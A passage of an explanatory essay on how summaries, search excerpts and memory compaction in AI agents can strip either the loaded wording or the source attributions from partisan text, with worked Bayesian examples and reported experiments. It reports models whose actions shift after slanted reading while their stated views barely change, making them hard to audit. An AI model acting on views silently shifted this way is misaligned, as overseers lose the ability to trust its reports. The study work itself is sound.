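# Summarization and memory compression as filters on ideological influence in AI agents

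## How a slanted source reaches an agent's conclusion

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. People ask agents questions that take research, such as what a new law changes or whether a policy worked in the cities that tried it. On political questions, much of the available material is partisan. When an agent forms its answer, it usually works from a search excerpt, a summary, a note or an entry in a memory store rather than the full text of a partisan article, and a language model wrote most of those shorter versions.

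A compression step is any point where the agent replaces a text with something shorter. These steps save space, but they may also change how much a partisan source sways the agent. A summary might drop an article's rhetoric and keep its evidence, so that the agent judges more soberly than it would have from the original. It might also keep the article's claims but drop the signs that the article was partisan.

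### Why agents shorten what they read

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The user's request, every search result, every page the agent opens and the agent's own reasoning all take up room in it. In *Context engineering*, a tutorial from the AI company Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) builds a research agent to compare eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each, roughly 329,000 in all. A model with a 200,000-token window, the limit for earlier Claude models, has to stop partway through. A model with a million-token window can hold all eight, but file contents then make up 96 percent of what it processes at the end of the run, and the agent has already taken notes on most of them.

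Even with a bigger window, developers shorten an agent's history early, because models recall details less reliably as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot, and every page kept in the window adds cost and delay to each later step. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that for some workloads Anthropic recommends summarizing the history at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, which is a few long articles' worth and a small fraction of what the window could hold.

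### Framing, in an invented article

A text can influence its readers without containing a false sentence. Communication researchers call this framing. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though not every frame does all four. Slant is framing that consistently favours one political side.

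Here is a short slanted article. The city, the group and the figures are all invented.

> **Rent control has Eastmere in a chokehold**
>
> Eastmere's building cranes have vanished since the council capped rents two years ago. The cap may have cost the city 4,000 new homes, according to an estimate by Build Eastmere, a landlords' campaign group. Permits for new housing fell by 30 percent in the first year. Tenants with a lease pay less than they otherwise would, but young families looking for a flat find nothing. The council should end the chokehold now.

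Suppose also that the article leaves out a local university study, published a month earlier, that found permits falling just as steeply in neighbouring towns with no rent cap.

All four of Entman's functions are present. The missing homes are the problem, the cap is the cause, young families are the victims, and repeal is the remedy. The half-sentence about tenants with a lease is a concession to the other side, but it does little to change the overall picture. Entman distinguished scattering a few opposing facts through a text from challenging its dominant frame, and he thought journalists who follow the rules of objective reporting often manage only the first.

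Compression can affect the parts of this framing differently. One part is the selection of facts. The article includes the fall in permits but omits the comparison with neighbouring towns. *NeuS* (2022), a paper on neutral news summaries, uses the term "informational framing bias" for selecting information in a way that sways readers. Entman held that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

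Loaded wording also slants a source. "Chokehold" conveys disapproval that "cap" does not, and *NeuS* classes such language as lexical framing bias. For their 2013 paper *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky collected Wikipedia edits made to remove bias, many of which replace a single word. One edit changes "McMansions" to "homes", and another changes a description of Israeli forces "liberating" the eastern half of Jerusalem to say they "captured" it.

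The remaining part is attribution, together with the degree of doubt attached to it. The article gives the figure of 4,000 homes a provenance (a record of where the claim came from), namely a landlords' campaign group. It also gives the figure an epistemic stance, meaning how firmly the text puts a claim forward: as fact, as probable, as rumour or as somebody's opinion. Here the stance sits in two words, "may have". Recasens and colleagues discuss such cues under the heading of epistemological bias. A person who "claimed" something sounds less believable than one who "stated" it, and research that "revealed" an effect sounds more conclusive than research that "indicated" one. The bias can run either way, by casting doubt on something well established or by lending certainty to something disputed. (They keep the term "framing bias" for loaded wording alone. Entman's wider sense takes in all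 three parts, since he counts a text's sources of information among the places where its frame shows.)

In the Eastmere article, the word "chokehold" pushes the reader towards the landlords' view, while the attribution "according to an estimate by Build Eastmere, a landlords' campaign group" gives the reader a reason to be cautious. Deleting the loaded word makes the article less persuasive by removing an unwarranted influence, but deleting the attribution makes it more persuasive.

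### From search result to answer

Suppose a resident of another city asks an agent whether a rent cap would mean fewer new homes there. The agent runs a search, which returns a ranked list of titles with short excerpts, and uses these to choose which pages to open. The excerpts can be very short. In He's tutorial, the search tool returns one matching line per document and cuts it at 120 characters. If the search engine in the Eastmere case shows the headline and the first 23 words of the article, the agent receives the chokehold, the vanished cranes and the words "The cap may have cost the city 4,000 new homes". The excerpt keeps the word "may" but omits the name Build Eastmere, which comes just after the cut. If the agent opens no pages, it gets nothing more from the article.

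If the agent does open the page, it may still not receive the whole text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lets developers filter a page with code, so that only the relevant parts reach the context window. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the software converts the page to plain text and truncates it at 100 kilobytes, after which a small model writes a concise answer from what is left, according to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025). The main agent then works from that answer. For the Eastmere article it might read:

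> Eastmere capped rents two years ago. Housing permits fell by 30 percent in the first year, and Build Eastmere, a landlords' campaign group, estimates that the cap may have kept 4,000 new homes from being built in the city. The article calls for repeal.

This is a good summary. It removes the loaded word and keeps the attribution but, like the original, it doesn't mention the university study.

Next the agent writes down what it wants to keep. It may write a note for the task in hand, or it may store a memory outside the context window for later sessions to read. From this point on it normally works without the page. One version of the note uses a format that Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, proposes for agent memories:

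> CLAIM: the rent cap cost Eastmere 4,000 new homes
> SOURCE: estimate by Build Eastmere, a landlords' campaign group
> CERTAINTY: hedged
> AS_OF: two years after the cap

Another version is shorter and reads more smoothly:

> Eastmere's rent cap cost the city 4,000 new homes. Housing permits fell by 30 percent.

Both notes leave out the word "chokehold" and the university study, but they differ in how they attribute claims and how much doubt they express. That difference gets harder to repair as the work goes on. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, describes how legitimate content can gain persistence and authority as it passes from a page into a prompt, then into memory, then into a later decision. For example, an agent that reads a claim as one group's estimate on Monday can treat it as background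 knowledge by Friday.

A long task may then lead to compaction, in which a model summarizes the agent's whole working history, including its notes, and the agent continues from the summary. The labelled note might survive as "Landlords' group: Eastmere cap may have cost 4,000 homes. No independent figure yet." The unlabelled one might become "Evidence so far: rent caps reduce supply (Eastmere lost 4,000 homes)". This version also turns a claim about one city into a claim about rent caps in general.

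Finally, the agent answers the user from what is in its context window. If it has the labelled note, it can report that a landlords' group thinks Eastmere's cap may have left the city with 4,000 fewer homes, and that it has seen no independent confirmation. It might also search for an independent figure and find the university study. If it has the smooth note, it has no reason to search and presents the Eastmere figure to the user as fact.

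### Two hypotheses

The labelled note is an example of shielding, in which compression reduces a source's unwarranted effect on the agent's judgment. Some of the article's effect is warranted, because permits in Eastmere did fall and an agent that ignored this would judge worse. The effect is unwarranted where it comes from the article's loaded word, from its omission of the neighbouring towns, or from the agent giving the landlords' estimate more weight than an interested party's estimate deserves.

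The smooth note is an example of laundering, in which compression keeps a slanted claim but drops the source or the doubt that would have led a reader to discount it. Kwon (2026) uses the word similarly in *Manufactured Confidence*, for a rewrite that loses both the source and the tentative phrasing, though here either loss is enough. Laundering can be unintentional, and Kwon stresses that the basic case needs no attacker, only a memory system working normally.

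If the shielding hypothesis is right, a partisan source distorts an agent's conclusions less when the agent works from compressed versions of the source than when it reads the source in full. If the laundering hypothesis is right, compression keeps the source's claims but drops the reasons to discount them, so the agent gives those claims at least as much weight as it would have if it had read the original.

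The same mechanism could plausibly lead compression to remove both a source's slanted rhetoric and its hedges and attributions. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon points out that developers tune memory systems for low token counts, speed and accurate retrieval, all of which reward dropping words that do not carry the answer. Those words include hedges, attributions and dates, which are easy to lose in English because a sentence is complete without them. Kwon contrasts this with the many languages whose grammar requires speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone. Loaded words such as "chokehold" do not carry the answer either, so a compressor that reduces a text to its bare claims should remove them too.

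Both hypotheses can therefore be true of one note, which may shield the agent from an article's wording while hiding where its claims came from. Which effect is stronger could also depend on the model and on whether the text is a search excerpt or a stored memory. Some notes will omit the slanted claim entirely, which removes the distortion but can also remove the permit figures.

### Why faithfulness does not decide between them

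Researchers who evaluate summaries call a summary faithful if the text it summarizes supports everything in it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) looks for hallucinations, which are parts of a summary that the input document does not support. *Averaging Bias* (2026) applies the test sentence by sentence, instructing the evaluating model to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it.

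Faithfulness measures a summary against its source, and the source may be one-sided. The model-written summary of the Eastmere article above is entirely faithful, and it leaves out the university study because the article did. If the model had added a true and useful sentence about the study, the summary would have been unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept accurate additions like this, but they also reported that researchers had reached no consensus on the question.

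Faithfulness also doesn't capture everything that happens to a text when it is summarized. *Summary Explorer* (2021) separates faithfulness, which concerns what a summary adds, from coverage, which concerns how much of the document it reflects, so omissions are a matter of coverage. Under the annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence remains consistent with its document even if it omits some or all of the specific details. Chen, Pan and colleagues see the same gap in compaction, since an omission produces no contradiction for a faithfulness metric to detect. Better coverage would help preserve an attribution that was in the article, but it would not supply a study that the article never mentioned.

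Slanted wording can also go undetected. Entman borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease threatens 600 people and a health programme will save 200 of them. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the programme equally accurately. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from news summaries. A human-written line reports that shops in South Africa sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, "a study says". In a model's summary of the same article, the country is "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both can be compatible with the facts, but the model's version adds a judgment and omits the study.

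A strict evaluator should reject the smooth note on Eastmere, because "cost" claims more than "may have cost". But it would pass "The cap may have cost Eastmere 4,000 new homes", even though that sentence still leaves out the landlords, the reader's best reason for caution. A faithfulness check would therefore catch some laundering and miss some, and it would pass a summary that kept "chokehold" as readily as one that dropped it. Finding out whether compression shields the agent from a source's slant or launders that slant requires looking at what the agent concludes. One way is to measure the retained share, which is the shift a source causes after compression divided by the shift it causes when the agent reads it in full.

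## What compression can remove and what it can make worse

A summary of a slanted article could sway an agent more than the article itself would, even though the summary contains less. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, does not rule this out.

### The data processing inequality

Call the article S, its summary M and the agent's judgment J. Suppose the agent sees the article only through the summary, so that the article can affect the judgment in no other way. The three then form a chain, S → M → J, and the inequality is

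I(S; J) ≤ I(S; M)

I(S; M) is the mutual information between the article S and the summary M, the average amount (usually in bits) by which knowing the summary reduces uncertainty about the article. So the judgment cannot reflect more of the article than the summary preserved. By the same reasoning, if T is the truth or falsehood of the article's main claim, and the summarizer works from the article alone, then I(T; M) ≤ I(T; S). This means the summary cannot be better evidence about the claim than the article was.

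This is a limit on the information that gets through, but how far the agent's opinion moves also depends on how the agent interprets what is left. A person who mistakes a rumour for an eyewitness report can become nearly certain of it, even if the rumour carries almost no information. Compression can delete the attribution that would have prevented this mistake.

An ideal reader never does worse with the full article than with a summary, because it can ignore whatever the summary would have left out. But a reader that is susceptible to loaded words may judge better with less information, so the inequality doesn't show that agents should always read the full text.

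### One claim in four versions

Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that Eastmere's rent cap reduced housebuilding. A partisan source then asserts the claim, which it would do with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.7 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply the prior odds of 1 to 1 by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.7, which gives odds of 9 to 7, or a probability of 0.56. The reader learns little, because the source would probably have made the claim either way.

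Now suppose the reader doesn't know who made the claim and treats the source as neutral, that is, as one that would assert the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, and the reader's probability that the claim is true rises to 0.80.

To add the effect of wording, it helps to switch to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because separate influences then add up. The partisan assertion is worth 0.25 and the neutral one 1.39. Suppose that loaded wording such as "chokehold" adds another 0.5, although it is no evidence at all. (All of these numbers are invented to show the mechanism.) There are four versions the agent might read:

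| Version | Log-odds | Probability | Excess over 0.56 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text: loaded wording, source named | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Summary: plain wording, source named | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Summary: plain wording, no source | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.67 |
| Excerpt: loaded wording, no source | 1.89 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 2.05 |

Removing only the tone helps, because the reader's belief then matches exactly what the evidence warrants. Removing both the tone and the source leaves the reader worse off than reading the raw article would. The last row is the worst case, and it resembles the search excerpt that kept "chokehold" but cut off just before the name Build Eastmere.

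None of this violates the data processing inequality. The partisan source's choice to assert the claim or stay silent carries only about 0.05 bits of information about whether the claim is true, compared with about 0.28 bits for a neutral source. A reader of the unattributed summary receives the partisan source's signal but updates as if it came from a neutral one.

The unattributed summary is worse than the article because mistaking the partisan source for a neutral one adds 1.13 to the log-odds (1.39 minus 0.25, before rounding), while dropping the loaded wording subtracts only 0.5. If the loaded wording had added more than 1.13, even the unattributed summary would have been an improvement. So the theory alone isn't enough to determine whether shielding or laundering has the larger effect.

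The result also depends on what the reader assumes about unnamed sources. If a more suspicious reader assumes that half of them are partisan, averaging the two kinds of source gives a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.45 and a probability of 0.65, slightly better than with the full text. Readers do better with the unattributed summary than with the article if they assume that more than about 39 percent of unnamed sources are partisan.

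The example also assumes that the reader discounts a source it knows to be partisan, and language models vary widely in how far they act on what they know about a source. Suppose a model ignores source labels and treats every source as neutral. It reaches 0.87 from the full article and 0.80 from either summary. Deleting the attribution does it no further harm because it wasn't using the attribution, so laundering in this sense can hurt only a reader that would have discounted the source. This model is still badly wrong, but its retained share of 0.81 would make compression look mildly protective.

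Models depart from Bayes' rule in other ways too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how much weight models give to their own prior view when outside evidence proposes an answer. A Bayesian reader would give the prior log-odds a weight of one. On arithmetic problems, the nine models tested gave it between 0.20 and 0.65. This makes no difference at a prior of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero, but it matters when the agent starts out sceptical. With a prior of 0.2, the unattributed summary would bring a Bayesian reader to 0.50, while a reader that gave its prior a weight of 0.4 would reach 0.70. If the arithmetic result carries over to political claims, an agent's background knowledge protects it less than it would protect a Bayesian reader.

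### What the retained share measures

The retained share in the table is each version's shift from the prior of 0.5, divided by the full text's shift of 0.18. A share above one means compression made the source more influential. The share is 0.0625/0.18, or about 0.35, for the summary that names its source, and 0.30/0.18, or about 1.67, for the summary that doesn't.

A lower retained share is not always better, because the partisan source is still weak evidence. It warrants a shift of about 0.06, so a perfect summary in this example has a retained share of 0.35. A summary that dropped the claim would score zero and leave the reader slightly underinformed. Each shift is clearer when split into the update the source warrants and the excess. The full article moves the reader by 0.18, of which 0.12 is excess. The unattributed summary moves the reader by 0.30, of which 0.24 is excess.

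Doubling the excess more than doubles the loss in accuracy. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) scores a model's stated probability by its squared distance from the exact Bayesian answer, which equals the expected loss in accuracy under the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. The reader's loss is about four times as large with the unattributed summary as with the full article (0.056 against 0.014).

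Nobody knows the exact warranted update for a real article. The retained share is convenient because it needs only the agent's judgments before reading, after the full text and after the summary. It can mislead when the full text barely changes the agent's judgment. If an article shifts a judgment by 0.01 and its summary shifts it by 0.03, the share is 3, though neither shift matters much. The share also depends on the scale used. In log-odds, the two summaries score 0.33 and 1.85 instead of 0.35 and 1.67.

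### Three notes from one source

An agent may store several notes on the same topic, such as one from the search excerpt, one from the article and one from a news site that repeats the landlords' estimate. If all three have lost their source and the agent reads them as neutral reports, it multiplies the odds by 4 three times. This error, called double counting, turns even odds into 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98. The correct answer is still 0.56, because the second and third notes only repeat the first.

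Labelling each note as partisan only partly solves the problem. A reader who applies the ratio of 9/7 three times reaches 0.68, the same as one who read the loaded article once. To get the right answer, the reader also has to know that the three notes came from the same source.

Many reports are neither pure copies nor fully independent. For example, two articles by different writers may rely on the same campaign group. Shao and colleagues cite a standard formula for sources whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance. If the errors have correlation ρ, then k reports carry as much information as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three reports are therefore equivalent to 3 independent reports when ρ is 0, 1.5 when ρ is 0.5, and 1 when ρ is 1.

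Shao and colleagues tested this with artificial problems in which two sources each issued three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report was right 65 percent of the time. The prompts included which reports shared a source and how closely their errors were related, so every problem had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted partly dependent reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 did not, and when a source's three reports were pure copies, worth one report in total, it gave them a total weight of about 2.9.

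An instruction to count each source only once, meant to prevent double counting, discards good evidence when reports share a source label but have independent errors. In a test on 744 such problems, Opus and Sol followed the instruction every time, and their answers moved further from the exact posterior. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165, and its answers moved slightly closer. Removing information hurt the two models that had been using it well and helped the one that hadn't, so the value of a compression step depends on the model reading the text as well as on the text itself.

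The stronger models could count correctly because the prompt told them where the reports came from. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) also stated the reports' origins in its prompts. For the open model Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the final choice by 2 percentage points. Having a second speaker pass on the same report changed it by 6 points, and giving that speaker a separate original record changed it by 59. If a set of notes leaves out where reports came from, a model reading it has no basis for telling a repeated report from a separate record.

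Without reliable provenance, a model may use differences in wording to judge whether reports are independent. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested language models on judging whether claims in news reports are true. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 percent of claims after one report, 76 percent after three identical copies and 86 percent after five. When the reports differed in wording, it accepted every claim. An agent may therefore mistake one source for several, because a model that summarizes an article twice will usually phrase it differently each time. A note stating that all the copies came from one source did not fix the problem, because Gemini then rejected every claim, including true ones, apparently taking the note as a warning.

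### Facts the article left out

Slant also works by omission. Suppose the author of the Eastmere article would have written the same words whether or not the university study existed. Then the article carries no information about whether the study exists, and by the data processing inequality, neither does any summary made from the article alone, however capable the summarizer is. A careful summarizer could point out that the article gives no figures for towns without a rent cap, but information about whether such figures exist would have to come from another document or from something the summarizing model learned in training.

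A reader could still allow for the omission by asking what a source of this kind would leave out. People often fail to do this, an error economists call selection neglect. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied it in a setting where the correct inference was fairly easy. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to show at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

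In one round the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100 and had an expected value of 70 each, so the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. The median participant answered 120. In a control group, the screen also displayed a 70 for each hidden number. This gave people no new information, but their median answer was 110.

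The middling answers came from a mixture of people, about 60 percent of whom either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them and averaged what they saw. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help. An on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests to Enke that people otherwise didn't think of them. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of others.

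These experiments involved people, and language models may do better or worse. But Enke's participants had the information to make the correction, because they knew how the computer chose which numbers to hide. Readers of a news article rarely know how its evidence was selected, and the nearest substitute is knowing who is behind the article. An agent that knows the Eastmere article relies on a landlords' campaign group can guess that inconvenient comparisons would be missing, and should infer little from their absence. If the agent sees only an unattributed note, the same omission is misleading, because a neutral author who knew of a contrary study would probably have mentioned it. Compression can't restore the missing study, but it makes the omission more harmful if it drops the source.

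### The sleeper effect in people

Human memory can also separate a claim from its source. In the sleeper effect, a message that people at first discount because they have a reason to distrust it becomes more persuasive over time. Psychologists first noticed a delayed rise in persuasion among American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film during the Second World War. The gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

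In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people messages on subjects such as antihistamines and atomic submarines, attributing each to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first. Later their influence faded, while the influence of the untrustworthy sources held steady or rose slightly. Participants could still recall the untrustworthy sources, which Hovland and Weiss had expected them to forget. The researchers concluded that the link between message and source had weakened, so that thinking about the topic no longer brought the source to mind.

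Research on source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from, examines the same weakness more broadly. In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants rated product statements labelled either as advertising or as the findings of a trustworthy tester. The label strongly affected how credible people found the statements when they first read them, but had much less effect at a later test. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, cites the sleeper effect as a reason such warnings help only briefly.

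The sleeper effect is weaker and more conditional than its reputation suggests. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. Agreement rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, both among people given a reason to distrust the message and among people who saw no message. Among people given a reason to trust the message, it fell by an average of 0.21. The gap in persuasion between trusted and distrusted messages therefore shrank mainly because the trusted ones became less persuasive.

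A genuine rise did appear under certain conditions. It was about 0.25 standard deviations when the reason for distrust came after the message and the audience had the ability and motivation to think about the arguments. The rise was also larger when the warning had at first cancelled most of the message's effect. The kind of warning seemed to matter too. Explicit disclaimers were followed by a rise of 0.22, and untrustworthy sources by only 0.02. (All the disclaimers came after the message, so part of this difference may be due to timing.)

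Of the human results, the one on sources is the closest match to AI agents, and that effect is nearly zero. Taken literally, the human evidence would predict little laundering. But people in these experiments often remembered something about the source and forgot much of the message, whereas a stored note can keep a claim word for word indefinitely and omit its source from the start. People in sleeper-effect studies also discounted the message at first and later drifted back towards it, but an agent that opens an unattributed note may never have seen the source. The useful comparison is therefore between an agent that has the attribution and one that doesn't, since there is no gradual fading to measure.

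Losing attributions makes an agent trust partisan sources too much and careful sources too little, a direct counterpart to the tendency of trusted and distrusted messages to converge. Suppose a careful source asserts a claim with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. A reader who knows this should raise the probability they assign to the claim from 0.5 to 0.95. If a note omits the source and the reader assumes it was neutral, they raise it only to 0.80, the same as for the unattributed partisan claim.

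In a 1953 experiment included in the meta-analysis, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the untrustworthy source just before the delayed measurement. Agreement with the message fell by 0.21 standard deviations among those participants and rose by 0.11 among those who got no reminder. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the result is only suggestive. An agent whose note includes the attribution gets an equivalent reminder every time it reads the note.

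## How far agents are moved by reading slanted text in full and in excerpts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six language models 51 questions about political issues, had them read a long political text, and then asked the same questions again. Grok 4 changed 27 percent of its answers on average, or about 14 of the 51. The least affected model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed 7 percent. In another version, the models researched the same texts on the web, working mostly from short excerpts and their own summaries. Comparing the two versions gives a first, rough estimate of how much of a slanted source's effect remains after compression.

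### Fourteen political texts

Each question asked the model to support or oppose a policy, such as stricter gun control, rent control or a nationwide ban on TikTok. Seven of the 14 texts leaned conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* and the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership 2025*. The other seven leaned progressive, including the first volume of Karl Marx's *Capital*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. The models read up to 80,000 words of each text.

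Some texts had far more effect than others. GPT-5 changed 31 percent of its answers after reading *Mandate for Leadership* but only one answer after reading Burke. Grok 4 changed 51 percent after *Mandate for Leadership*. Conservative texts generally had more effect than progressive ones. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, changed 27 percent of its answers after conservative texts and 9 percent after progressive ones. Geng and colleagues think this is because the models started with mostly progressive answers and so had more room to move right.

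The models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Movement away from a model's original position counts as positive, and movement toward it as negative. The seven conservative texts moved Grok's ratings by an average of 37 points and GPT-5's by 6. The progressive texts moved both by less than one point.

Little of this movement seems warranted. Claude changed 16 percent of its answers after reading Burke's book, which dates from 1790 and contains no evidence about TikTok, the minimum wage or most of the survey's other subjects.

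When the researchers gave four models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative texts, the models generally changed more answers the more they read. With two progressive texts, any change usually came early, and further reading added little. So shortening a text might weaken its influence even if the shorter version were just as slanted per sentence.

How easily a model is persuaded in an argument does not reliably predict how much reading will affect it. In a separate part of the study, one model tried to talk another out of its positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed its stated position 73 percent of the time when the other model argued from information, compared with 27 percent for Claude. But reading political texts affected Claude more than GPT-5.

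### Reading compared with research

In the research version, the prompt named a text and told the model to find relevant sources on the web, copy their full contents into its context and summarize the key points. The agents often copied only short excerpts and wrote short summaries. Geng and colleagues attribute the incomplete copying to copyright restrictions set by the model providers.

The researchers asked the models for their views and also gave them tasks in which the choice of action implied a political position. In one task, the agent worked at a border checkpoint, with tools for inspecting applications and approving or denying entry. It turned away a traveller who had no documents, and a second model, acting as judge, classified the refusal as support for stricter immigration controls.

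The table shows the percentage of answers or actions that changed and the retained share, which here is the percentage after research divided by the percentage after reading.

| Model | Stated view: reading | Stated view: research | Retained share | Action: reading | Action: research | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 0.13 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 0.58 | 17.8 | 14.9 | 0.84 |
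| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 0.73 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 0.40 | 23.3 | 24.7 | 1.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 0.79 | 15.6 | 10.8 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 0.83 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 0.89 |

At face value, research protects models' stated views much better than their actions. GPT-5 hardly changed its stated views after research, but it changed about as many of its actions as it did after reading the text itself. Such an agent would be hard to audit, because asking for its opinion would reveal almost nothing about the change in its behavior.

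Some of these figures are doubtful, though, because they don't match the averages of the paper's own text-by-text results. For Grok's actions, those averages are 32.5 percent after reading and 23.3 percent after research, which makes the retained share 0.72 instead of 1.06. GPT-5's average shift after reading is 10.4 percent instead of the stated 13.5, but this barely changes its share.

The two versions also differ in more than length, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of compression. A model in the reading version had the author's own words. A model researching *Capital* could have found encyclopedia articles, reviews and economists who reject Marx, and it chose which of these to use. If its views moved less, that could be because it read less, chose its sources well, or found material that was less slanted to begin with. The reading version also involved some compression, since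 its prompt asked the model to summarize the parts that captured the spirit of the text, but the original stayed in the context window alongside the summary.

### How much of the change is random

A model can change an answer for reasons unrelated to slant. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) reports that context irrelevant to a task can change individual predictions without the changes showing in overall accuracy. Geng and colleagues counted every changed answer, regardless of direction, and do not describe a comparison run in which the models read a neutral text.

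Random changes add roughly the same amount to the numerator and denominator of the retained share, so they push it towards one and make compression look less protective than it is. If Gemini would change 20 percent of its actions whatever it read, reading the text would account for only 5.6 of the 25.6 points, and research for only 3.6 of the 23.6 points. The retained share would then be about 0.64, not 0.92.

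The 20 percent figure is invented, but Gemini did change between 23 and 33 percent of its actions after each of the 14 texts. We would expect this if most of the changes had little to do with what it had read.

In *The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026), a summary of the work for a general audience, Jiayi Geng argues that statistical tests show the shifts are systematic. For each model, the paper tests whether the average proportion of changed answers is greater than zero. But a proportion can't be negative, so random variation would also pass this test. The 0-to-100 ratings are much better evidence of a real effect, because random changes in both directions should tend to cancel out.

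The text-by-text results allow a rough correction. Random changes should be about as common after a conservative text as after a progressive one, so subtracting one average from the other removes most of them. What remains is the extra effect of the conservative texts, in percentage points:

| Model | Stated view: reading | Stated view: research | Action: reading | Action: research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
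| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | −1.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | −1.6 | 4.3 | −0.1 |
| Grok 4 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 31.3 | −5.2 |

On this measure, the contrast between stated views and actions mostly disappears. The conservative texts had an extra effect on both when the models read them, but little or none when the models did research. GPT-5's stated views follow this pattern, with a gap of 9.5 points after reading and −0.6 points after research.

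The correction is imperfect, since it would also give zero if both kinds of research had moved the models equally far in opposite directions. The samples are also small. The percentages for actions are consistent with about 39 tasks per text, so a single changed action shifts the result by 2.6 points. Still, the claim that research protects stated views but not actions depends on numbers that random variation could easily have produced.

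A proper control would include neutral reading, chosen with some care. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measures how passages that a model happens to see affect its later choices, and includes neutral passages for comparison. Neutral passages about working arrangements raised the models' preference for remote work by 7.9 percentage points compared with no passage, while neutral passages on other topics raised it by 1.7. Both estimates are uncertain (the 95 percent interval for the first runs from −2.2 to 16.6), but the choice of baseline affects the conclusion. Compared with the on-topic neutral passages, an opinion piece in favour of remote work looks less influential and one in favour of offices looks more influential.

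There is also no strong reason to expect stated views and actions to agree. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and found the usual left-of-centre answers. He then had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and their votes did not follow the same pattern. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Similarly, an officer in the border task who turns away a traveller without documents may be applying the existing rules, whether or not the officer wants them to be stricter.

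### A few sentences from each text

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating compression, because the shortened version uses only the author's own words. Geng and colleagues used a text-embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors so that their meanings can be compared, to find the sentences in each text most relevant to each survey topic. In one condition they blanked out the top 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences and gave the language model the rest. In the other they gave it only those top sentences, which amounts to an extractive summary, one made entirely of sentences copied from the source.

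They used three conservative and three progressive texts and ten survey topics, so each result for one side rests on about 30 answers. For conservative texts, the percentages of changed answers were:

| Version of the text | Grok 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.0 | 16.7 |
| Top 10 sentences removed | 86.7 | 16.6 |
| Top 200 sentences removed | 90.0 | 6.7 |
| Only the top 10 sentences | 76.7 | 10.0 |
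| Only the top 50 sentences | 90.0 | 13.3 |
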